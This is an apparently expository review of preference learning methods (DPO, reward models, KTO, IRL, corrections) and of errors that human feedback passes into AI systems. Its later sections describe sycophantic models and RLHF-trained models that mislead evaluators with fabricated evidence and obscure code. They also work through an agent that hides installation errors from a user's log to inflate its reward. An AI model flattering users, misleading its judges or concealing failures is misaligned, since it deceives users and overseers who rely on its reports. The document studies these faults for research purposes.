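In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) work out how training with a separate reward model compares to training without one when the reward model or the policy is too limited for its task. They assume unlimited data and perfect training, and judge policies by true reward minus the KL penalty.

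| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the best behaviour** | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| **Policy cannot** | Separate reward model at least as good | Either can win |

The three-option example belongs in the lower left cell. The separate reward model learns the true reward, and reinforcement learning then finds the best policy available. Shi and colleagues prove that in some cases of this kind DPO can't match that result, even when it runs online with a carefully designed way of choosing new responses.

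An example for the upper right cell is a reward model for the cup robot that can only multiply the delivery time by a weight. No weight gives B the highest reward, so reinforcement learning will train the robot to take the wrong route. A policy that can give each route any share can learn shares of 23%, 63% and 14% from the same comparisons.

Ordinary DPO and a separate reward model do equally well if they can express exactly the same limited set of rewards. Online DPO can beat both in some cases because its comparisons concentrate on what the current policy does.

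Shi and colleagues think that in a language model, the policy is more likely to be limited than the reward model. A reward model only has to judge the finished response, while a policy has to choose each token by the value of everything that may follow, which depends on the reference policy as well as the reward. For example, the probability of beginning an answer with "Call" has to reflect every way the sentence might continue. They suggest this is why developers can often use a reward model much smaller than the policy.

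Their own experiments used GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019, with an existing harmlessness scorer as the true reward. In the first test, they limited the policy by freezing half of its layers, and gave the separate route the true scorer instead of a reward model learned from comparisons. The separate route beat online DPO, which shows what a perfect reward model could do. When they instead limited the reward model by training only its last layers, online DPO won. The separate route also lost with both limits, which they attributed to an especially weak reward model.

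They also cite larger studies that fit the pattern. Reinforcement learning beat DPO in two studies that had a perfect reward signal or a good reward model, while DPO beat reinforcement learning in the original DPO experiments, where the reward model was small and briefly trained. They interpreted these results after the fact, and nobody measured in advance how limited each model was.

### How much data each route needs

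DPO and training with a separate reward model can give different results even when neither the policy nor the reward model is limited. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which a response has two tokens and the reward for the first depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ comparisons, a reward model that uses this sparsity can reduce its error to roughly $k \log d / n$, while DPO's error stays around $d/n$. If 100 of 10,000 features matter, DPO's error is about eleven times as large, ignoring constants.

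DPO loses the advantage because its policy has to learn the value of a first token, which includes the reward expected from the second. That expected reward can depend on all the features, even if the reward function depends on only a few.

The theorem is narrower than the headline figure suggests. The better rate requires a method that limits how many features it uses, which generally means searching through an impractical number of combinations. For a computationally efficient method, the guarantee is only $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$. The lower limit on DPO's error holds once $n$ reaches about $d^2$, or 100 million comparisons in this example. At that point the efficient method's guaranteed error is about 0.003 and DPO's is 0.0001, so the proof establishes an advantage only for the impractical method, and ordinary reward-model training uses neither of these methods.

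The experiments are more encouraging for separate reward models. Shi and colleagues trained both kinds of reward on between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons of which response was better or safer, and the separate model performed better as the number of comparisons fell. But Razin and colleagues would also expect a separate model to do better on new responses from the same dataset, because the wording is new even when the subject is familiar. The experiment therefore does not distinguish between the two explanations.

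## Ratings, demonstrations and corrections as feedback

People can also rate what a robot does, show it what to do, or correct it by pushing its arm. To learn from this feedback, an algorithm needs a model of why people give it, just as learning from comparisons requires a choice model.

### Reward-rational choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose one model for all of these. The robot treats whatever the person does as a choice $c$ from a set $\mathcal{C}$ of things the person could have done. A reward can score a trajectory but not a push or a sentence, so a grounding function $\psi$ translates each option into a trajectory. With a noise scale of $s$, the probability of the choice is

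$$P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp\big(r(\psi(c))/s\big)}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} \exp\big(r(\psi(c'))/s\big)}.$$

If the options are two trajectories, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

| Feedback | Options the robot assumes | What the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two routes on display | The chosen route |
| Demonstration | Every possible route | The demonstrated route |
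| Correction | Every push the person could have given | The robot's route, bent smoothly to follow the push |
| Off switch | Pressing it or leaving it alone | Stopping there or carrying on |
| Rating | Praise or criticism | The robot's route or the one the person expected |

What the robot should conclude from feedback depends on what other feedback the person could have given. The instruction "Do not go into the water" is consistent with standing still, but a person who wanted the robot to stand still would have said so.

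When a person compares options, the developer knows what the options were, but for most other feedback the robot has to assume them. Jeon and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, because a person giving a demonstration can choose among far more routes than anyone could list, but the robot may be wrong about which ones were available.

Suppose a chair blocks route B and the owner carries the cup along route A, over the laptop. The robot has the correct time penalty, half a point per second, and initially assigns equal probability to laptop penalties of 0 and 2. The table gives the probability it assigns to a penalty of 0 after observing the owner's choice.

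| Noise scale | Robot knows B was blocked | Robot thinks B was available |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58% | 64% |
| 1 | 60% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 58% | 88% |

If the robot knows B was blocked, changing the noise scale by a factor of four hardly affects its belief about whether the owner cares about the laptop. If it thinks B was available, it becomes much too sure that the owner doesn't care, and this overconfidence grows the more reliable it thinks the owner is.

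*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* suggests that a robot unsure which options a person was choosing from may do better to err towards less harmful kinds of mistake.

### TAMER, COACH and the learner's current skill

TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2008, learns to predict a trainer's ratings and takes the action with the highest predicted rating. According to *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), TAMER assumes that the trainer has an ideal policy in mind and rates each action by the return it would lead to under that policy. The rating already accounts for the future, so the robot doesn't have to plan. The rating also doesn't change as the robot becomes more skilled.

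*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) notes that a user could teach a backflip this way without being able to do one. But the user has to work out which movements deserve credit and foresee any long-term harm.

TAMER can fail if the trainer rates only immediate results. In an example from *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021), going left earns about 4 at once and 14 in the long run, while going right earns about 10 at once, so a robot that maximises its next rating goes right. TAMER also did poorly in the paper's grid-world test when the ratings reflected only immediate reward.

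In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan and colleagues report that people's ratings depend on what the learner can already do. They model a rating as the advantage of an action under the learner's current policy $\pi$,

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s),$$

which measures how much better the action is than what the learner usually does.

If the owner's rewards for routes A, B and C are −4, −3 and −4.5, a robot that always takes C receives a rating of +0.5 when it first tries A, while one that always takes B receives −1 for trying A.

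Suppose the robot starts with C, tries A once for +0.5, then tries B for +1.5 and switches to it. Its next nine trips along B earn 0, because they are no better than usual. B's average rating is now 0.15, so a robot that treats ratings as lasting values goes back to A. It gets −1 for this unnecessary trip over the laptop, which lowers A's average to −0.25, and it returns to B.

COACH, the method MacGlashan and colleagues propose, avoids this by never storing the ratings. After a rating $f$, it changes the policy's weights in the direction

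$$f\, \nabla \log \pi(a \mid s),$$

so praise makes the action more likely, criticism makes it less likely, and a rating of 0 changes nothing.

Because people take time to react, the algorithm also needs an estimate of the delay. If the estimate is wrong, the robot applies the feedback to the wrong movement. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which applies COACH with neural networks, a delay of just over a second worked, compared with 0.2 seconds in the original experiments. COACH also relies on the trainer to track the robot's progress. A trainer who still thinks of the robot as a beginner will keep praising route A after it has learned route B.

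### Turning live ratings into comparisons

Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, use ratings to train a reward model so that the robot can keep learning after the trainer leaves. They start from GUIDE, an earlier system whose reward model predicts the ratings themselves. Predicting ratings works badly if the trainer's standards change. Ji and Chen found that the same person sometimes gave very different ratings to nearly identical moments at least 100 steps apart. They attribute this to rising expectations, although a lapse of attention could have the same effect.

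Pref-GUIDE compares each rating only with others from the same five seconds. Suppose a rating is the true reward plus an offset for the trainer's current standards, $f = r + b$. If $b$ stays constant for those five seconds, it cancels when one rating is subtracted from another. The system counts a pair as a tie if the ratings differ by less than 5% of the scale, then fits a Bradley–Terry reward model to the pairs. Ten ratings make 45 pairs, but the pairs contain no more information than the ten ratings. They also don't directly compare behaviour from the start of training with behaviour from the end.

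The data came from 50 people who had rated agents in three visual games for 5 or 10 minutes each. The agents then trained for another 15 to 50 minutes on the learned rewards. For the 15 people who had scored highest on cognitive tests, Pref-GUIDE beat GUIDE in every game. When Ji and Chen included all 50 people, Pref-GUIDE fell slightly below GUIDE in a treasure-hunting game.

A second version has all 50 people's reward models vote on each pair and trains a new model on the share of votes. This version did best in every game with either group of trainers. In the two harder games, it also beat a dense reward that experts wrote from distances and explored area. Pooling everyone's data in one model worked better than voting in the simplest game, bowling, but worse in the other two. Voting requires many trainers for the same task, which a household robot won't have.

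### Adding ratings to comparisons

For language models, Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, add ratings to the comparisons that DPO uses. Let $\Delta$ be the preferred response's log probability ratio minus the rejected one's, and $g$ the difference in their ratings. One of their methods, ML-RDPO, minimises

$$-\log \sigma(\beta \Delta) + \frac{(g - \beta \Delta)^2}{2V},$$

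where $V$ is the variance of the error in the rating difference. The first term is the DPO loss, and the second keeps the difference in implicit reward close to the difference in ratings.

If the owner always prefers B to A and rates it one point higher, and $\beta$ and $V$ are 1, ML-RDPO stops widening the gap at about 1.23, while DPO would keep widening it. A second method, RDPO, adds the ratings to the reward the policy should maximise. This shifts the target gap but does not stop the gap from widening when the answers are unanimous.

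Ratings help most when one response is so much better than the other that people almost always choose it, because their choices then reveal little about the size of the difference. Known error bounds for methods that use only comparisons grow exponentially with the range of possible rewards. Viano and colleagues prove bounds without this growth for accurate ratings, and also prove that methods that use ratings tolerate some error in them.

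Viano and colleagues tested RDPO and ML-RDPO on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Averaged over these models and two benchmarks, RDPO had the highest win rate and ML-RDPO the second highest, ahead of DPO and of methods that used only ratings. Viano and colleagues suggest that the ratings in such datasets are fairly reliable because they come from evaluators such as GPT-4. People may use a rating scale less consistently.

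One reason to add ratings is that a comparison doesn't show whether both responses are good or both are bad. But the difference between two ratings doesn't show this either, because 9 and 8 are as far apart as 2 and 1.

### Unpaired approval and Kahneman–Tversky optimisation

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down on each response shows whether two responses are both good or both bad, and users can give it without seeing an alternative. *KTO* (Ethayarajh et al., 2024) introduced a method for training a model directly on such labels. The method, Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, borrows from prospect theory, in which people judge an outcome as a gain or loss from a reference point, such as their current wealth. Each further unit of gain or loss matters less to them than the one before.

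KTO applies this to the response's log probability ratio. Let

$$u = \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - z_0\right),$$

where the reference point $z_0$ is the policy's average KL divergence from the reference policy. In the form that *SLIME* (2026) gives, the loss is $\lambda_D(1 - \sigma(u))$ for a desirable response and $\lambda_U\,\sigma(u)$ for an undesirable one. A desirable response therefore counts as a gain only if its log ratio has risen by more than the policy's average drift. If bad labels are ten times as common as good ones, the developer can make $\lambda_D$ ten times as large as $\lambda_U$ to balance them.

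The logistic curve is steepest at the reference point and flattens on both sides, as prospect theory suggests. With $\beta$ and both weights equal to 1, the loss gradient with respect to $u$ has magnitude 0.25 for a desirable response at the reference point, but only 0.007 for one five units below it. Labels that the policy strongly contradicts therefore have almost no effect on training in KTO, as in Soft-TAC, the bounded loss for comparisons. This may explain the tolerance of noisy labels that *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) reports for KTO. But KTO may also learn little from a correct label on a response that the policy has made very unlikely.

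Ethayarajh and colleagues report that KTO matched or outperformed methods that use comparisons. They suggest that it works partly because it reflects human biases, but conclude that no loss function is best in every setting. The results are weak evidence for the psychological explanation, because users don't see log probability ratios or experience them as gains and losses. A loss function with the same shape could work well for purely mathematical reasons.

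A single label also loses information about degree. If the cup robot's owner approves of any delivery that takes less than eight seconds, A and B both get a thumbs-up. These labels give KTO no basis for favouring B, although one comparison would have shown that the owner prefers it.

### Inverse reinforcement learning and its many answers

An owner can also show the robot what to do by carrying the cup along B. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour is at least as good as every alternative. With a penalty of $c$ per second and $p$ for passing over the laptop, as in the hand-tuned template, a demonstration of B requires only that $p \ge 2c$ and $c \ge 0$. This rules out more rewards than a single comparison does, but it sets no upper limit on the laptop penalty. It also allows both penalties to be zero, because every route is then equally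 good.

A common remedy is to apply the reward-rational choice formula, with every possible trajectory as an option, and find the reward that makes the demonstrations most probable. As with comparisons, occasional mistakes help determine the size of the laptop penalty, which has no upper limit if the demonstrations contain no mistakes.

Demonstrations in varied surroundings help more. If a chair blocks B and the owner takes A instead of C, the robot learns that $p \le 5c$, provided it knows about the chair. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) point out that people find it hard to think of an informative set of environments, and that building several for a physical robot may be impractical.

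IRL usually assumes that the demonstrator's mistakes are random and that worse mistakes are rarer, but real mistakes can be systematic. Suppose the owner steers the arm with a keyboard and can't manage the tight turn on route B, so the cup always goes along C. If the robot's only features are time and the laptop, it can explain C as the best choice only by inferring that the owner doesn't mind slowness or likes it.

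More demonstrations then increase the robot's confidence in the wrong reward. With a noise scale of 1, the probability that the owner chooses C is 14% under the true reward, but would be 81% if the owner instead gained half a point per second. Five demonstrations of C are therefore more than 6,000 times as likely under the false reward as under the true one.

Even a skilled demonstration may not show how the person wants a machine to behave. Palan and colleagues cite a study in which people wanted autonomous cars to drive less aggressively than they themselves did.

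### What a push on the arm teaches

A correction is easier to give than a full demonstration because the robot does most of the work. The owner pushes the arm at one point, and the robot bends the rest of its path smoothly to match. It then assumes that the new path is better than the old one and changes its weights by

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,\big[\Phi(\text{new path}) - \Phi(\text{old path})\big],$$

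where $\Phi$ lists the feature totals and $\eta$ sets the size of the step.

Suppose the robot starts with a penalty of 1 per second and none for the laptop, and $\eta$ is 0.45. It sets off along route A, and the owner pushes it onto B, which takes two seconds longer and avoids the laptop. This correction lowers the time penalty to 0.1 per second and raises the laptop penalty to 0.45. The robot now ranks the routes B, A, C, as the owner does.

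If the robot has no feature for the laptop, the only difference it can detect is the extra two seconds, so it infers that the owner minds delay less.

| Owner's push | Time penalty afterwards | Route the robot takes next |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1.00 | A |
| From A to B | 0.10 | A |
| From A to B | −0.80 | C |
| From C to B | 0.55 | A |
| From A to B | −0.35 | C |
| From C to B | 1.00 | A |

After five pushes, the robot is back to its original behavior and has never chosen B by itself. A designer who tunes the same template by hand gets the same switching between A and C. A negative time penalty also harms performance on other tasks, because it makes the robot dawdle even on a bare table.

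The robot can detect that a feature is missing by checking how well its existing features explain the pushes. If time is the only feature and the options are the three routes, no weight gives B a probability above 34%, barely better than chance. Adding the laptop feature can bring the probability close to 100%. If the owner keeps choosing B and no weight explains it, the robot should stop changing its weights and ask for help. However, random pushes would fit equally poorly, so the robot should first check that the pushes are consistent.

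*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* removes the need for a feature list by using a neural network as the reward. The robot generates many small variations of the path the person gave it, then trains the network to score the person's path above them. It can also give the network any features it already has. In simulations and a user study, this approach learned tasks more accurately than existing methods, particularly when the person wanted something the designers had not anticipated. The network still needs an input that shows where the laptop is.

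### Combining kinds of feedback

Reward-rational choice also offers a way to combine different kinds of feedback. If the pieces of feedback are independent given the reward, the robot multiplies their probabilities, using a different noise scale for each kind. Multiplying exaggerates the evidence if the same error affects several pieces. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were the most informative feedback at the start, and comparisons became more useful later for refining the reward.

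DemPref, the method of Palan and colleagues, first uses demonstrations to get a rough distribution over the weights of known features, then chooses comparisons to narrow it down. In simulations, one demonstration followed by 10 comparisons worked as well as 30 comparisons without a demonstration in a driving task, 35 in Lunar Lander and 20 in a task where a robot arm had to reach a goal. Three demonstrations did worse than one in the reaching task, where good demonstrations were harder to produce.

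Fifteen people then trained a physical robot arm to reach a goal while avoiding a block and staying close to the table. Each person used both IRL with five demonstrations and DemPref with one demonstration and 15 comparisons, in varying order. The researchers had chosen these amounts so that a simulated user would do about equally well with either method. The participants judged that the robot did the task better when trained with DemPref, and they preferred DemPref for future training (p = 0.02 for each). They did not find DemPref significantly easier to use. Each comparison took about 45 seconds to generate, so each person waited about 11 minutes in total.

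Many participants struggled to steer the arm. The robots trained by IRL also often didn't try to reach the goal, because IRL had put too much weight on avoiding the block. In one test layout, the block was closer to the arm than in training, so staying away from it outweighed reaching the goal. A cup robot with a laptop penalty of $50c$ has the same kind of fault.

Palan and colleagues' formula for learning from demonstrations may have contributed. It leaves out the sum over alternative trajectories, so it favours any weights that give the demonstration a high score, even if those weights score other trajectories higher. The user study also had no group that gave only comparisons, so it doesn't show how much the single demonstration helped.

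Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, use all the feedback throughout training instead of in two stages. Their method, LEOPARD, turns everything into rankings. A good demonstration ranks above all the robot's own attempts, and a deliberately bad one ranks below them. The probability of trajectory $\tau$ coming out above the set $W$ of trajectories ranked below it is

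$$\frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{e^{R(\tau)} + \sum_{\tau' \in W} e^{R(\tau')}},$$

where $R$ is the learned return and the noise scale is 1. This avoids a sum over every possible trajectory, because $W$ contains only behaviour that the system has recorded.

Brown and colleagues tested LEOPARD on four simulated tasks, with 16 runs for each condition. When they combined kinds of feedback, they used less of each. For example, a mixture of two kinds used half as much of each as a test with only one. The table shows the true reward at the end of training, with standard errors.

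| Feedback | Half Cheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 4,960 ± 574 | −252 ± 2 | −163 ± 20 | 1,510 ± 491 |
| Good demonstrations | 5,020 ± 555 | 580 ± 199 | −34 ± 26 | 3,000 ± 390 |
| Comparisons and good demonstrations | 5,650 ± 386 | 670 ± 116 | −140 ± 50 | 2,630 ± 322 |
| Good and bad demonstrations | 2,870 ± 609 | 883 ± 79 | −169 ± 107 | 754 ± 339 |
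| All three | 3,640 ± 603 | 514 ± 133 | −120 ± 11 | 1,580 ± 296 |

Adding comparisons to good demonstrations never clearly improved results, since both apparent gains are smaller than their uncertainty. Adding bad demonstrations improved results in Cliff Walking, where there is an obvious disaster to demonstrate, but worsened them in Half Cheetah and Ant. The Cliff Walking averages leave out a few runs with extreme losses, including three of the 16 runs that used only good demonstrations.

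LEOPARD did much better than the usual sequence of IRL followed by comparisons, scoring 2,630 on Ant against −766 for the best version of the sequence. However, the same IRL method scored 1,780 on Ant when given twice as many demonstrations and no comparisons, so the sequence was a weak baseline for learning from a mixture of feedback types.

All the feedback in these tests was synthetic. The good demonstrations came from agents trained on the true reward, so they had none of the clumsiness that DemPref's users complained about. If the cup robot's owner can demonstrate only route C, LEOPARD will rank that demonstration above the robot's own trips along B, and comparisons will be needed to correct the error.

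A robot can also choose which kind of feedback to request. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) weigh how informative each kind has been, how much effort it requires, and how likely the person is to answer. They tested the method on avoiding side effects, such as breaking a vase, in four simulated environments, and report that it needed relatively little feedback.

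Methods that learn rewards from human feedback assume that the feedback is accurate, but the robot can still misread it. After a correction, the robot treats every action except the one the person chose as unacceptable. If its owner moves a cup from A to B to keep it clear of a laptop, the robot also rules out C, even though C is clear of the laptop too. When a person has to pick the safer of two actions and both would break a vase, they pick one at random and the robot labels it acceptable. Both mistakes come from the set of options the robot assumes. It treats every alternative to a correction as rejected, and it doesn't allow for "neither" as an answer to a comparison.

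## Errors of judgement that feedback passes on to the system

A robot can misread accurate feedback, but the feedback itself can also be wrong. People may approve of a false answer because it agrees with them or sounds convincing, or approve of a botched job because they can't see the damage.

### Approval as evidence of what is good

Every method that learns from feedback assumes that what people approve of is, on the whole, good for them. Choice models allow for random errors, and some allow for disagreement between people, but they don't allow for errors that most people make in the same direction.

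Suppose a user states something false, and a chatbot can either correct the mistake or agree with it. The correction is worth 1 point to the user and agreement is worth 0, but the user overrates agreement by 1.5 points because it is pleasant. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the user prefers agreement with probability $\sigma(0.5) = 0.62$. A reward model trained on unlimited comparisons will learn to score agreement half a point higher than the correction. Using a bigger network or more data only makes the reward model reproduce the user's error more precisely.

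Training can then exaggerate the bias. If the reference policy agrees with the user half the time and the drift penalty β is 1, the best policy agrees 62% of the time, which is also how often the user prefers agreement. If β is 0.1, the best policy agrees more than 99% of the time.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between the true reward, the reward that human evaluators give, and the reward used in training. Developers can ask people to judge the policy's behaviour to find out whether the training reward departs from human judgement. But if human judgement itself departs from the true reward, asking more people with the same weaknesses will only confirm the error.

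### Sycophancy in preference data

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five assistants they tested. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted mistakes on 98% of questions when a user challenged its answers.

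To test whether human feedback encourages sycophancy, researchers had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset using 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. They then fitted a logistic model to predict from these features which response people had preferred. It predicted the preference correctly for 71.3% of unseen pairs, roughly matching the accuracy of a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive features, although no single feature changed the probability of preference by more than about 6 points. People also favoured truthful responses. When the researchers optimised responses against the reward model used to train Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

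Agreement isn't sycophantic if the user is right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore recorded both whether each user's claim was valid and how much the response agreed with it. They examined HH-RLHF and two other datasets: Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' answers, and Community Alignment, which samples people in five countries. The last column below leaves out pairs where both responses agreed with the user equally.

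| Dataset | Preferred response agreed more | Equally | Less | More, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

The preference for agreement is weak, and some of it is justified. When users made valid factual claims, the more agreeable response's win rate exceeded its loss rate by about 14 points in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. But when they made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

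Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that even justified agreement, in a dataset full of valid claims, may teach a model that agreement itself earns reward. The same confusion of a correlate with a cause makes reward models favour long answers. The researchers didn't train models on these datasets, so the effect of the 59% preference is unknown. Strong optimisation could amplify it, or the preference for truthful answers could outweigh it.

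Much sycophancy also appears before a model learns from comparisons. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters after each stage of training, using three benchmarks, in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. Models that had only learned to imitate example responses already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they had after training on comparisons. Training on comparisons raised the score in four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the other five.

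All three models used direct methods, so the results may not carry over to reinforcement learning with a reward model. The results also don't rule out human judgement as a source of error, because whoever writes or selects example responses decides what a good answer looks like and may mistake an agreeable answer for a good one.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The update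 also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the case doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good before the release, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval. User approval was now part of both the reward and the test, so the test was likely to miss the fault that the reward encouraged. OpenAI's Model Spec, a written description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but no evaluation before release measured it. OpenAI began restoring the earlier version on 28 April.

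Sycophancy varies widely between models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models, released between 2024 and 2026, prompts designed to elicit unwarranted agreement. The rate of such agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. Developers can evidently suppress the behaviour almost entirely, at least on prompts of this kind. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the prompt raised the rate for every model, by an average of 7 percentage points. OpenAI had also seen that memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse. The users in the experiment were synthetic, so its figures don't show how often the problem occurs in real conversations.

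### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

A model can also win approval for a wrong answer by arguing well for it. Wen and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter language models on reading comprehension and programming, and had people judge the models' work before and after training.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the passage. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run it on tests they wrote.

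The researchers used two reward models for reading, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and one on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. The last column below covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
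| Reading, general | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models became more persuasive but hardly more accurate. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators did worse than if they had guessed. They were still trying, since they used the full three minutes in the reading task and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model.

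Before training, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves. After training, the arguments were consistent and included more believable made-up evidence, such as statistics. The programming model produced code that was harder to read, so the students had to rely on their tests, but its wrong programs could pass every test a student wrote.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that faults in the set-up produced much of this effect. In the reading task, the reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage, so it couldn't tell which answer was right. The policy saw only the start of each passage during training, and in 86–88% of cases that part didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The policy could therefore earn more reward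 by sounding convincing, but rarely by being right.

Chandna and colleagues reran the reading experiment with the general reward, using a newer model and giving both the policy and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. When they kept the newer model but again shortened the passages for the policy and withheld them from the reward model, accuracy hardly improved, though it no longer fell as the training reward rose. The change of model or prompting therefore accounts for part of the difference. They didn't repeat the human study or rerun the other two experiments. The original researchers replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because human judges often lack the full text too. The original paper doesn't mention the restriction.

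The original results still show that these outputs misled real people. They are weaker evidence that ordinary training produces such outputs, because a developer would normally let the model read the passage. Together, the two experiments suggest that a model learns to persuade when neither it nor its judge can determine the correct answer, but learns to answer correctly when both can.

### Judges who see only part of the behaviour

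In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse what happens when the policy can see everything but its judge cannot, as when a chatbot browses the web or runs commands out of the user's sight. They assume that the judge has a definite reward in mind and makes only the random errors described by the Bradley–Terry model.

Suppose the judge sees an observation $o(\tau)$, such as a log, instead of the whole trajectory $\tau$. The judge considers every trajectory $\tau'$ that might have produced it and gives each a probability $B(\tau' \mid o(\tau))$. If a given trajectory always produces the same observation, training on unlimited comparisons recovers

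$$G_{\text{obs}}(\tau) = \sum_{\tau'} B(\tau' \mid o(\tau))\, G(\tau')$$

up to a constant, where $G$ is the true return. Training then favours the behaviour that looks best to the judge.

In a simple example adapted from one of theirs, an agent can install a program for a user who sees only the log. A working program is worth 10 points, and doing nothing is worth 0. A failed installation is worth −10 if the log reports the error and −12 if it doesn't, because the user then discovers the problem later. Installing straight away works four times out of five. Checking the computer first prevents failure but loses 3 points for the delay.

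The agent can also suppress error messages, so that a failure leaves the log empty. The log is also empty when the agent does nothing. The user thinks an empty log is 90% likely to mean that the agent did nothing and 10% likely to mean a hidden failure, so the user's expected value for an empty log is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−12) = −1.2.

| What the agent does | True average return | Return learned from the log |
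|---|---|---|
| Checks first, then installs | 7 | 7 |
| Installs straight away, shows errors | 6 | 6 |
| Installs straight away, hides errors | 5.6 | 7.76 |
| Does nothing | 0 | −1.2 |

Hiding failures earns the agent more reward than preventing them, although it is the worst of the three ways to install the program. This remains true unless the user thinks there is more than about a 42% chance that an empty log means a hidden failure. A user who knew that the agent always hid errors would read the log correctly. Lang and colleagues show that the problem disappears if the judge knows the exact policy and reasons perfectly, but they call this unrealistic.

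They call behaviour like this deceptive inflation. Compared with the best policy, the agent leads the judge to overestimate its work by more, and earns more reward in training. The definition doesn't require the agent to intend anything. A judge who is too suspicious causes a different fault, which they call overjustification. If a successful installation normally leaves no message and the user assumes that silence means the agent did nothing, the agent may learn to print a long log that the user doesn't want. The agent then avoids being underrated but does worse by the true reward.

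They prove that if partial observation leads training to a policy that isn't truly optimal, and the truly optimal policies don't maximise the learned return, the trained policy must show at least one of these faults. The result also applies to direct preference optimisation, because that method's implicit reward fits the same judgements.

A developer who knows what the judge believes can try to correct for those beliefs, but the feedback may not contain enough information. From the user's answers, the developer can infer only that an empty log is worth −1.2 on average. Values of 0 for doing nothing and −12 for a hidden failure fit this average, but so do −3 and 15, which would make a hidden failure better than a working program. Lang and colleagues tested the correction in four simulated cases where ordinary training had failed. It found the best policy in three, though they attribute one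 of these successes to luck.

### More time and better views

More time helps with mistakes that people can find. The correct answers in the reading task came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit. But a careful judgement is useful only if the reward model has access to the information it was based on. The task-specific reward model imitated judgements made without a time limit, but it was not given the passage, and the share of wrong answers that evaluators approved still rose by 24 percentage points.

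There is better evidence for giving judges a fuller view. In the rerun by Chandna and colleagues, the same newer model learned little from shortened passages and reached 72% with complete ones. Judges may not need to see everything, and Lang and colleagues suggest combining low-effort judgements of partial observations with high-effort judgements of full ones. Suppose the user investigates a fraction $f$ of the empty logs and the reward model learns the average verdict. A hidden failure then earns $-12f - 1.2(1-f)$, and preventing failures becomes the better strategy once $f$ exceeds about 35%. However, the full record of an agent's work may run to thousands of lines, and reading it helps only judges who can understand it.

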